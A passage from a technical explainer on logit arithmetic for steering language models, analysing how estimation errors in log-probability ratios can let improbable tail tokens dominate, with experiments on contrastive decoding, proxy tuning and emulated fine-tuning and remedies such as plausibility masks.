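| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 29 | 9.2 | 3.1 |

With three separate models, as in proxy tuning, the weights are 1, λ and −λ, and the variance of the combined error is σ²[1 + 2(1 − ρ)λ²]. If the errors are independent and λ = 1, the variance is 3σ². The two-model form is noisier at the same λ because it multiplies the strong model's error by 1 + λ.

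Averaging, by contrast, reduces the variance. If *n* models each have weight 1/*n*, the variance is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], so averaging two models with independent errors halves it. A diverse set of models is sensible for averaging, which helps most when the models' errors are unrelated. The same set is a bad choice for logit arithmetic, because subtraction does least harm when the errors are identical.

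Whether PoEM, the method for combining models trained on different rewards, subtracts the common starting model depends on the guides' weights. The starting model's weight is one minus their sum, so if the guides' weights are positive and add up to one, the result is just an average of the guides. But Hamidieh and colleagues found that weakly correlated log-ratios partly cancel in such an average, which leaves the combination closer to the starting model than a model trained on the combined reward would be. They compensate by raising the strength, which scales up the noise left after averaging and gives the starting model a negative weight.

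### Which errors do two models share?

Fine-tuning starts from the untuned model's parameters, so the tuned model inherits errors that came from scarce data, the softmax bottleneck or the random starting values of an under-trained token. Tuning does little to correct these errors because the training loss is barely affected by tail probabilities, and they largely cancel in the log-ratio. The changes made by tuning remain, including accidental ones such as the offset described in *ECHO*.

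A large model and a tiny one have less in common, because they start from different random weights. Their hidden states also have different widths, so their bottlenecks distort different tokens. They may still share some errors if they learned from the same data with the same vocabulary. For example, a token missing from the data is under-trained in both.

Even models of the same size make errors they don't share, and these errors can't cancel in a ratio. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that Pythia models trained with different random seeds disagreed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as determiners and prepositions.

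A high correlation is also not enough to cancel the errors if they differ in size. Suppose the small model's errors are always twice the large model's. Their correlation is 1, but the log-ratio still contains an error as large as the large model's. If the errors are instead independent and the small model's have twice the standard deviation, the error variance at λ = 1 is eight times the large model's, compared with five times when the standard deviations are equal.

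Nobody can measure ρ directly in the tail, because the true probabilities are unknown. The distances between models' overall predictions give a rough indication of it. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase et al., 2025) estimated these distances from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 passages of text. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte between a fine-tuned model and its base, 0.95 between randomly chosen models of the same type, and 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type.

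This ordering is weak evidence for the argument, because a divergence includes the intended effects of tuning as well as the errors, and it mostly reflects likely text. In the same study, 410-million-parameter Pythia models with different seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, closer than a typical tuned model and its base. Pythia models of different sizes were between 0.15 and 1.7 bits per byte apart.

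Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, can introduce errors that related models share. Reducing the parameters to 8 bits shifted predictions by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, about as much as fine-tuning did. The shifts went in nearly the same direction within a family, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models, compared with 0.67 among models drawn at random (1 means identical directions). If this also holds for low-probability tokens, quantising two related models in the same way should make most of the error cancel in the log-ratio. Quantising only one would leave the whole shift in the log-ratio.

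In contrastive decoding, the expert and amateur usually learn to predict the same kind of text. If both were perfect, their ratio would be 1 for every token, so the log-ratio consists entirely of the expert's errors minus the amateur's. The method can still work because some of the amateur's errors, such as its tendency to repeat itself, are systematic and affect likely tokens.

### How an absurd token can win

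Li and colleagues give an example from the passage in which "1961" was the correct continuation. The expert gives the token "Net-Message" a probability of 3×10⁻⁹, and the amateur gives it 8×10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are close to zero, but their ratio is 37,500, and the log-ratio is about 10.5 nats. If the expert's figure were correct, the amateur's error would have added only about 3×10⁻⁸ nats to its loss in this context.

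With a net weight of zero, as in the original contrastive decoding, the score is the log-ratio alone. "Net-Message" then has the highest score of any token, and only the plausibility mask keeps it out of the text. If a competitor with an expert probability of 0.1, like "1961", had a log-ratio of 1, it would trail by 9.5 nats, and a program that sampled from these scores would pick "Net-Message" about 14,000 times as often. Doubling the amateur's weight, as in the GPT-2 runs, would widen the gap to 36 nats.

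A net weight of one makes implausibility count against a token. "Net-Message" starts with a log-probability of −19.6 and the competitor with −2.3, a handicap of 17.3 nats. Each unit of strength recovers 9.5 nats of it, so "Net-Message" takes the lead at λ ≈ 1.8. In general, token *b* overtakes token *a* at

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\log p_S(a)-\log p_S(b)}{r(b)-r(a)},$$

where *r* is the log-ratio. The odds change quickly around this point. "Net-Message" is 2,400 times less likely than its competitor at λ = 1, but 5.7 times more likely at λ = 2 and about 79,000 times more likely at λ = 3.

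The strong model therefore limits these errors only up to a certain strength. O'Brien and Lewis's usual strength of 0.5 is well below the crossing point in this example, while the strengths of 2.0 and 3.2 that Liu and colleagues used are above it. However, Liu and colleagues subtracted models tuned from a common ancestor, so noise should produce a log-ratio of 10.5 less often.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for contrastive methods in general, whether they compare models of different sizes or one model's predictions with and without a source document. If the probability in the denominator is very small, the ratio can promote a word that has a low probability under the preferred model.

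### From one token to the whole tail

When a program samples, tail tokens can do damage without any of them taking the lead, because there are so many. Suppose that the errors in the log-ratio follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and that they are unrelated to the strong model's probabilities. An error ε multiplies a token's weight by $e^{\lambda\varepsilon}$. Positive errors raise the total more than negative errors of the same size lower it, so the expected weight of the tail grows by the factor

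$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\varepsilon}\big] = e^{\lambda^2\sigma_r^2/2}.$$

For $\sigma_r$ = 2 nats, the factor is about 7 at λ = 1, about 3,000 at λ = 2, and about 7×10⁷ at λ = 3. An error of 2 nats in the log-ratio corresponds to an error of 1.4 nats in each model if the two models' errors are independent, and 4.5 nats in each if their correlation is 0.9.

The effect on the next token depends on how much probability the tail starts with. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) found in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* that a model's logits, sorted from highest to lowest, fall roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their rank, with a slope of 1.4 to 1.7. With a slope of 1.5 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the tokens ranked below the top 1,000 together have about 2 per cent of the probability. If steering leaves the top 1,000 unchanged and the log-ratios of the rest are pure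 noise with $\sigma_r$ = 2, the tail's share rises to roughly 3 per cent at λ = 0.5, roughly 14 per cent at λ = 1, and more than 90 per cent at λ = 2.

At high strengths the expected value overstates what usually happens, because most of it comes from errors about $\lambda\sigma_r$ standard deviations above zero. At λ = 3 and $\sigma_r$ = 2 this is six standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds about once in a billion draws. The largest of 50,000 errors is typically about 4.2 standard deviations and seldom exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln 50{,}000}$, or about 4.65. Leaving errors above 4.2 standard deviations out of the average reduces the growth factor at λ = 3 from 66 million to about 2 million.

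At such high strengths, a handful of tokens also hold most of the tail's weight, whereas at low strengths the noise is spread over thousands. With $\sigma_r$ = 2, the largest error is about 8.4 nats. A strength of 3 turns it into 25 nats, which multiplies the token's weight by nearly 10¹¹, enough to lift it from a probability of 10⁻⁹ past every plausible candidate.

The calculation underestimates the growth when the strong model is its own guide, because an overestimated token then starts with too much probability and also has an inflated ratio. If the errors of both models are normal and equally large, the exponent becomes $\lambda(1+\lambda)\sigma_r^2/2$, and the expected growth at λ = 1 is a factor of 55 instead of 7.

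Real errors may also have heavier tails than a normal distribution. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off only exponentially, with the same standard deviation of 2 nats, the expected growth is infinite for any λ above 0.71. A real vocabulary is finite, so the total stays finite, but the largest of 50,000 errors would typically be about 14 nats, compared with 8.4 under a normal distribution. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) points out that the log-ratio in contrastive decoding is an implicit reward up to a scaling factor. Heavy-tailed errors in the log-ratio are therefore also errors in that reward.

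Numerical noise matters much less at ordinary strengths. The mixture-of-experts model in the previous section had noise with a standard deviation of 0.34 nats. If normally distributed, noise of that size would multiply the tail's expected weight by only 1.7 at λ = 3. At λ = 20 it would multiply that weight by tens of millions, even if no error exceeded 4.2 standard deviations.

### Dividing two estimated densities

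Statisticians met this problem before language models existed. They often need the ratio of two densities, for example to correct for differences between a training sample and the population of interest. Volker, de Wolf and van Kesteren (2024), in *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data*, warn that estimating each density and then dividing tends to magnify the estimation errors. *Density-Difference Estimation* (2012) explains that two-stage estimates of this kind often perform poorly because the first stage is carried out without considering how its results will be used, so a small error there can cause a large one in the second stage.

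Logit arithmetic is also a two-stage estimate, since neither model's training accounts for the later division of one model's probabilities by the other's.

The alternative is to estimate the ratio directly. One common method mixes equal numbers of samples from distributions *p* and *q* and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a sample probability *c* of coming from *p*, then *c*/(1 − *c*) estimates *p*/*q* at that point without estimating either density. According to Volker and colleagues, direct estimation typically outperforms dividing separate estimates in simulations, and its advantage grows with the number of dimensions.

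Direct estimation would not reveal the correct ratio for "Net-Message". At the expert's probability of 3×10⁻⁹, the token would appear about once in 300 million samples from this context, so the classifier's training data would almost certainly contain no examples of it there. The classifier's estimate would depend on how it generalised from other tokens and on any penalty against extreme values. With a suitable penalty, the estimate would probably be moderate. When two models are trained separately, nothing pulls their ratio towards a moderate value, so any mismatch between their tiny probabilities directly changes the ratio.

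It is also possible to change the quantity being estimated. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, note that ordinary density ratios often fluctuate strongly, and propose a relative ratio, which is always smoother. It replaces the denominator with a mixture of the two densities,

$$\frac{p(w)}{\kappa\,p(w)+(1-\kappa)\,q(w)},$$

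and can never exceed 1/κ. With κ = 0.1, the value for "Net-Message" would be about 10 instead of 37,500.

### The variance of importance weights

Importance sampling is another field in which ratios cause trouble. It estimates an average under one distribution with samples from another, and weights each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. If the samples come from the reference and the target is the strong model, the weights average 1, and their variance is

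$$\sum_w \frac{p_S(w)^2}{p_R(w)} - 1.$$

The sum in this formula is also the local normaliser of the two-model form at λ = 1. At strength λ, the normaliser is the average of the weights raised to the power λ + 1, so increasing λ makes it a higher moment, which depends more on the largest weights. At λ = 1, "Net-Message" contributes 0.0001 to the normaliser and its competitor contributes 0.27. At λ = 2, they contribute 4.2 and 0.74.

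*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a study of rare-event simulation, notes that rare but very large weights dominate variance-based analyses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens their influence. Two models can therefore have a small divergence and still produce an enormous ratio for a particular token.

In importance sampling, the variance often overstates how many samples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the number needed is about the exponential of the divergence in nats. For example, estimating averages for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, using samples from a fair coin, takes about 10¹⁶ samples according to the divergence, but 3×10²¹ according to the variance. The variance is so large because of outcomes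 that the fair coin almost never produces, and a sample that lacks them can still give a good estimate.

An importance sampler that drew tokens from the amateur model would almost never encounter "Net-Message", which the amateur model gives a probability of 8×10⁻¹⁴. But a decoder computes the ratio for every token in the vocabulary at every step, so the outliers are always among the candidates.

### The density chasm and telescoping

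Direct estimation also fails when two distributions are too far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density chasm and find that it appears when the divergence exceeds roughly 20 nats. A classifier can then separate the samples almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of the ratio, so improving the estimate does little to reduce its loss. In a toy problem, they estimated the ratio between a very narrow bell curve and a broad one, using a classifier with one adjustable parameter and 10,000 samples. The estimate was far from correct, although the classifier could represent the correct ratio and a simple search could find the minimum of its loss. Increasing the number of samples exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

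Their solution is to build a chain of intermediate distributions between the two ends. Neighbouring distributions in the chain are hard to tell apart, which forces the classifiers to learn accurate ratios. Multiplying these gives the ratio between the ends:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_m} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}.$$

Each intermediate sample is made by blending a sample from one end of the chain with a sample from the other, or by replacing parts of one with parts of the other. On the toy problem, the chain recovered the ratio almost perfectly from the same 10,000 samples.

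Telescoping can fail because each classifier learns from samples of two neighbouring distributions, but its estimate must also be accurate at the ends of the chain. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which Rhodes and Gutmann co-wrote, did find harm. With two well-separated bell curves and three intermediate distributions, all four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions but inaccurate on samples from the two ends. The paper proposes training one classifier to distinguish all the distributions at once, including auxiliary ones that overlap with both ends. Later work has made the steps infinitely small, and *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025)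 gives a faster way to train such estimators and proves bounds on their error.

Over whole texts, the divergence between two language models can far exceed 20 nats. Kishino and colleagues found a median of 0.40 bits per byte between a tuned model and its base, which amounts to about 270 nats over their average passage of 972 bytes. For a single token of about four bytes, it is only about 1.1 nats. Working token by token is a kind of telescoping, because the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. But a low average divergence per token doesn't rule out large errors on low-probability tokens, because these tokens contribute so little to the average. "Net-Message", for example, adds only about 3×10⁻⁸ nats to the divergence between the expert and the amateur.

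Inserting intermediate models would not help logit arithmetic. If several versions of a model were saved during fine-tuning and the ratios between successive versions were multiplied, every intermediate probability would appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancel. This would leave the same ratio with the same errors. Splitting the ratio into steps improves the estimate only if a classifier learns each step's ratio directly.

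### What a combination needs to behave as intended

One theoretical result gives conditions under which the errors cancel completely. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, start from a base model, add the log-probabilities of several specialised models and subtract the base model's once for each specialist:

$$\log p_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\,[\log p_i - \log p_{\text{base}}].$$

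The theorem requires all the models to assign positive probability to the same tokens, so that the ratios exist. It also requires each specialist to match the base model exactly except at the positions where its skill applies, and no two skills may apply at the same position. The simplest version also requires the text at each skill's positions to be independent of the rest of the text. A more general version lets the text so far determine which skill applies.

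In a toy experiment, the base model copies a string of letters, one specialist replaces every A with K, and another replaces every M with B. At an A, the second specialist makes the same prediction as the base model, so its ratio is 1. The base model's probability then cancels against the denominator of the first specialist's ratio, leaving the first specialist's prediction. This removes the base model's errors, and no normalisation is necessary. The combination made both replacements correctly in every unseen string tested.

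Language models always satisfy the first condition because a softmax never outputs exactly zero, but the condition still allows denominators as small as 8×10⁻¹⁴. The matching condition requires a specialist to share all of the base model's errors wherever its own skill does not apply, but real fine-tuning changes predictions there too. The cancellation also requires the strong model and the reference to be the same model and the strength to be exactly 1. The theorem therefore does not cover contrastive decoding, emulated fine-tuning across model sizes or amplification at higher strengths.

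The combination can still work when the conditions hold only approximately. Kumar and colleagues combined Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with one version tuned for mathematics and another tuned for programming. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved:

| Test | Base | Coding specialist | Maths specialist | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
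| MATH (mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The combination outperformed the coding specialist on both programming tests and kept most of the maths specialist's gains. The conditions suited subtraction because all three models shared an ancestor, the strength was 1, and the program always picked the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. The only safeguard in the denominator was a floor of −10,000 on the base model's log-probabilities, which is far too low to affect a token like "Net-Message" at −30.

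Adding more specialists made the output much worse. The combined model often produced what looked like a complete program and then continued with gibberish. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the specialists disagreed about when to stop, which left too much probability on tokens that continue the text. Growing noise is another possible cause, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. With *k* specialists, the base model has a weight of −(*k* − 1). If the errors are independent, going from two specialists to four raises the error variance from 3σ² to 13σ². If their correlation is 0.9, the variance rises from 1.2σ² to 2.2σ².

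## How badly does generated text suffer when the tail is left alone?

Leaving the tail alone ruins the text in some experiments and makes no visible difference in others. When researchers switched off the safeguards in contrastive decoding, the models produced something close to random tokens. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning also subtract one model's predictions from another's, yet they produce fluent answers without a safeguard. The methods differ in several ways, and few experiments vary one difference at a time.

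### Contrastive decoding without its mask

Li and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2022. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL the first 32 words of Wikipedia passages and had it write 256 more tokens. At each step, they subtracted GPT-2 small's predictions from GPT-2 XL's. One run used the plausibility mask, which kept only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, and another left it out. A third run kept the mask but sampled from the scores instead of using beam search.

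| Version | MAUVE | Coherence | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, beam search | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 17.8 |
| Mask, sampling | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 18.5 |
| No mask, beam search | 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 200,000 |

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. Its score is close to 1 when the two have similar distributions and close to 0 when the distributions hardly overlap.

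Coherence measures whether the text stays on topic, using the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the prompt and the continuation. Ordinary sampling from GPT-2 XL scored 0.57, and always picking the most probable token scored 0.62, even though it made the model repeat itself endlessly. A score of 0.23 therefore means the text had lost nearly all connection with its prompt.

Diversity is the fraction of two-token sequences that are distinct, multiplied by the same fractions for three- and four-token sequences. The maximum score of 1.0 is a bad sign here, because normal English often repeats pairs such as "of the".

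Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, computed here with a separate model, GPT-2 medium. A perplexity of 17.8 means the text was about as predictable as a series of choices among 18 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 200,000 is about four times the vocabulary size, so GPT-2 medium assigned the tokens lower probabilities, on average, than a uniform distribution over the vocabulary would.

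An appendix to the same work reports much less damage from removing the mask, with a MAUVE of 0.88 on Wikipedia text, but that row of results is almost certainly a copying error. All nine of its numbers match those in the row above, which describes a different experiment.

The collapse comes from the score itself, not from unlucky sampling, because beam search looks for the highest-scoring text instead of sampling. The score is the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's, so the net weight is zero. In the GPT-2 runs, the amateur's temperature of 0.5 doubles the subtraction and lowers the effective net weight to −1. The highest scores then go to tokens like "Net-Message", to which the amateur gives almost no probability, and a better search would only find more of them.

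Newer models fail in the same way. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) describe a writing tool that avoids clichés by subtracting λ times the logits of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models from Alibaba. They tested every combination of the subtraction, a penalty on stock phrases, and a set of fluency controls. The controls are a minimum probability under the larger model, a penalty on repeated tokens, and a ban on repeated phrases.

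With the subtraction alone, perplexity under the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to about 54,000. With all three components, it was 71 in creative tasks, compared with 5.9 for the plain model. Much like Li and colleagues, Khan and Wester attribute the collapse to subtraction suppressing likely tokens while nothing suppresses the impossible ones. After the combination, their program also applied top-p filtering, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*, but this doesn't help once a false positive holds most of the probability.

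This experiment is harder to interpret than the one with GPT-2. The tool matches tokens between the two models by spelling and subtracts nothing from those without a match, which shifts their scores relative to the others for no linguistic reason. Some of the collapse may come from this shift. The fluency controls were also switched on and off together, although only the minimum probability removes tokens for being implausible.

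### Combinations that work without a filter

Mitchell and colleagues tested emulated fine-tuning under conditions in which tail tokens should do the most harm. They sampled at temperature 1, without top-p filtering or any limit on the number of candidates. Combining a large untuned model with a small tuned one still closed nearly 70 per cent of the gap in factual accuracy between small and large tuned models, averaged over two generations of Llama models and Falcon.

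"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" warns that the ratio between the large and small untuned models' probabilities could become extremely large for improbable and poorly modelled tokens. The paper tests the effect by setting this ratio to 1 for every token outside the small tuned model's top-p set, so that the large model can no longer promote those tokens. GPT-4 then counts factual errors in the responses and scores helpfulness by estimating how likely a critical user is to be satisfied.

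| Top-p threshold | No filter | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors per prompt | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.352 | 0.348 |
| Helpfulness (per cent) | 66.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe these results as mild improvements, but only one of the three filters reduced the number of errors. If this test used 256 prompts, like their main experiments, the four versions made about 77, 74, 90 and 89 errors, and chance could easily produce differences this small. GPT-4's judgments are also noisy. It agreed with human annotators on whether a response contained any error only 61 per cent of the time, although it was usually right in the disagreements that Mitchell and colleagues checked. The test would have revealed a collapse like the one in contrastive decoding, but could have missed an occasional odd word.

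Proxy tuning uses the same formula, and Liu and colleagues tested it in 2024 on standard benchmarks. They steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version. They used no mask and decoded greedily, always picking the highest-scoring token.

| Test (per cent) | 7B chat | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
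| GSM, maths word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Proxy tuning closed 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and its chat version, averaged over these tests and one for toxicity. Results varied widely between tests. Proxy tuning closed only about half the gap in mathematics, but it outperformed the chat model on the open-ended questions of TruthfulQA, which are designed to invite common misconceptions. None of these scores suggests broken text, and Liu and colleagues describe the sample responses as completely fluent.

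The arithmetic changed the untuned model's top choice at only 13.5 per cent of positions in the maths problems and 17 to 25 per cent in the other tests. With greedy decoding, an error in the tail affects the output only if it raises a token above every other candidate.

An unlikely token that reaches the top of the ranking may be the right one. Liu and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on worked maths solutions that give the final answer after four hash signs. When they used it to steer the larger models, more than 99.7 per cent of the answers followed this format, although the untuned models had assigned the hash signs an extremely low probability. A large log-ratio in the tail can therefore reflect either something the small model learned or an error, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

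For programming problems, Liu and colleagues sampled instead, at a temperature of 0.8. The share of problems solved on one benchmark rose from 33.7 to 65.7 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 62.0 to 70.7 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one. They also applied top-p filtering at 0.95 to the combined distribution, which weakens this as evidence that sampling is safe. Their measure was also lenient, because it estimates the chance that at least one of ten attempts works, so several attempts can turn into gibberish without affecting the result.

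Proxy tuning also works on a newer model with a guide from another family. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, convert language models to predict the next byte, which lets them combine models with different vocabularies. They steered the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned version of OLMo 2 1B. Accuracy rose from 55.3 to 76.6 per cent on GSM8K, the same kind of maths problems as above, and from 27.8 to 59.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The tuned OLMo model alone scored 51.9 per cent on GSM8K and 35.2 per cent on MMLU.

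Working with bytes may itself protect against noise in the tail. There are only 256 possible bytes, whereas a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. A byte's probability is also a sum over all the tokens that could supply it, so the more likely tokens usually dominate the sum and errors in the rare ones have little effect. Hayase and colleagues did not test this, and their result may not apply to methods that combine models' predictions over whole tokens.

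### How the damage grows with strength

If tail noise were the main problem, text should deteriorate quickly beyond some strength. Most published sweeps over strength show a gradual change instead, but most also stop early or keep a safeguard on.

Khan and Wester varied λ with their fluency controls switched on:

| Strength λ | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 12.5 | 42.8 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
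| Similarity to the prompt | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Perplexity levels off at high strengths partly because of the minimum probability, which was between 0.2 and 1 per cent depending on the task. If every token has a probability of at least 0.2 per cent under the larger model, perplexity under that model cannot exceed 500, and with a minimum of 1 per cent it cannot exceed 100. The sweep therefore shows the effect of subtraction among fairly plausible tokens but gives little evidence about the tail.

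The higher perplexity at λ = 1.2 did not make the text less coherent to readers. Sixteen volunteers gave it an average coherence rating of 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for text from ordinary sampling. The study was small, and each volunteer saw only one text per system and task. But it suggests that a perplexity of 40 can reflect unusual wording rather than the gibberish seen at 54,000.

Liu and colleagues varied the strength of proxy tuning from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. As the strength increased, answers became steadily more truthful, but the share that were informative peaked at 0.4. They suggest that the model declines to answer more often at higher strengths. If so, the drop in informative answers would be an exaggerated effect of the tuning itself rather than a result of noise.

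*ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to models that reason about images, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the guide. It reports clear gains at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, but accuracy drifted down to the small guide's level as the strength approached 1.5, the highest tested. Accuracy could fall well below the guide's at higher strengths, because the formula increasingly favors the token with the largest log-ratio, even if the guide gives that token a low probability. *ProxyThinker* incorrectly treats the guide's own score as the limit of infinite strength.

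Smaller models may tolerate less contrast. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), which presents another contrastive method, finds that average accuracy peaks at a strength of 0.2 for Qwen3-1.7B and then slowly declines. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy holds steady or improves up to 0.7. The paper suggests that larger models have more refined representations and can tolerate stronger contrast, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

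*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) also reports a rise and fall in an image generator. When a smaller pair of models steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, five of six quality scores followed an inverted U as strength increased, and the sixth levelled off. These models don't choose from a vocabulary, so improbable tokens cannot cause the decline. The paper attributes it to over-optimisation, meaning that the reward increases at the expense of everything else. The same could happen in language models, so a drop in quality at high strength does not prove that there is noise in the tail.

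### What separates the cases?

The table compares the experiments that had no mask or minimum probability.

| Experiment | Net weight | How the program picks tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, GPT-2 XL | 0 (−1 counting the amateur's temperature) | beam search | collapse |
| Cliché avoidance, Qwen2.5 7B | 1 − λ | sampling, then top-p | collapse |
| Emulated fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B | 1 | sampling at temperature 1 | no visible harm |
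| Proxy tuning, Llama 2 70B | 1 | greedy | no visible harm |
| Proxy tuning for code, Llama 2 70B | 1 | sampling, then top-p | no visible harm |

Net weight fits the pattern best. It was one in every combination that worked. In the GPT-2 experiment it was zero, or −1 counting the amateur's temperature. The cliché-avoiding tool's default strengths, 0.6 to 1.5, give net weights from 0.4 down to −0.5. A low net weight also explains why beam search failed, since a low probability from the strong model then reduces a token's score too little. This explanation is an inference, because none of these experiments changed the net weight while holding everything else fixed, and in Khan and Wester's sweep it fell as the strength rose.

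**Shared errors** could explain the pattern equally well. Both collapses involved subtracting a small model from a larger one, with no other model to offset the small one's errors. In emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning, the small tuned model started out as a copy of the small untuned one, so their errors in the tail should largely cancel. The filter in emulated fine-tuning may have made so little difference because the small tuned model's probabilities already compensated for the noise in the ratio that the filter removed. Nobody has tested this directly either.

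Li and colleagues varied how closely the models were related, but with the mask on. A larger size gap between expert and amateur gave better text. Pairing GPT-2 small with GPT-J, which a different organisation had trained on different data, also worked well, with a MAUVE of 0.93. Replacing the amateur with a model that counts three-word sequences lowered MAUVE to 0.73. These results show which amateurs provide a useful contrast among plausible tokens, but not which would do the least damage in the tail.

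The choice between greedy decoding and sampling cannot explain the difference alone, because beam search collapsed in one experiment while unrestricted sampling worked in another. The only direct comparison here was made with the mask on, and sampling lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.85. At a net weight of one, greedy decoding should still be safer, particularly for long texts. If sampling has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a bad token at each step, about 23 per cent of 256-token texts will contain at least one. At 1 per cent, about 92 per cent will. A bad token can also spoil the rest of the text, because the model has to continue from it.

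Researchers have varied strength more often than any other factor, but none of the sweeps above clearly covers the case where it should matter most. The theory predicts severe damage when sampling from the whole vocabulary at a net weight of one and a strength of 2 or 3. Emulated fine-tuning and the main proxy-tuning experiments used a strength of exactly 1, so their success doesn't show that higher strengths are safe.

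Adding log-probabilities without subtracting any seems harmless. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) weighted a fine-tuned model's logits by 0.7 and its untuned ancestor's by 0.3, which is the two-model form with λ = −0.3. On reasoning problems that the tuned model had failed, every weight they tried for the tuned model, from 0.5 to 0.8, worked better than sampling again. This fits the theory, since a weighted average reduces independent errors.

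Experiments have directly tested only one of these effects, the benefit of the mask. That benefit is harder to interpret when a program samples, because the mask makes sampling less random as well as removing false positives. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports that, for models that answer questions about images, sampling with the mask and no subtraction performed as well as several contrastive methods. This doesn't undermine the GPT-2 result, because both GPT-2 runs used beam search.

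*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) separates the effect of the mask from that of the contrast by comparing greedy decoding, ordinary sampling, sampling with only the mask, and full contrastive decoding. Adding two unmasked versions, with net weights of zero and one, would show whether the net weight protects the text.

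## How do truncation, clipping and weaker guidance repair the problem?

A decoder can keep tail noise out of the text by removing unlikely tokens before it picks the next token. It can also keep those tokens but limit how much the log-ratio changes their probabilities, or weaken the steering for every token. Most of these repairs take only a line or two of code, but they can treat the same token very differently.

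An invented example shows the differences. A large model continues the text "Add two cups of". The guide is a small model tuned on health-food recipes, and the reference is the same small model before tuning. The vocabulary has five tokens.

| Token | Strong model | Guide | Reference | Guide ÷ reference | Log-ratio (nats) | Combined, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 23.2% |
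| sugar | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 12.0% |
| milk | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.69 | 6.8% |
| quinoa | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 2.3 | 9.7% |
| Ltd | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100,000 | 11.5 | 48.4% |

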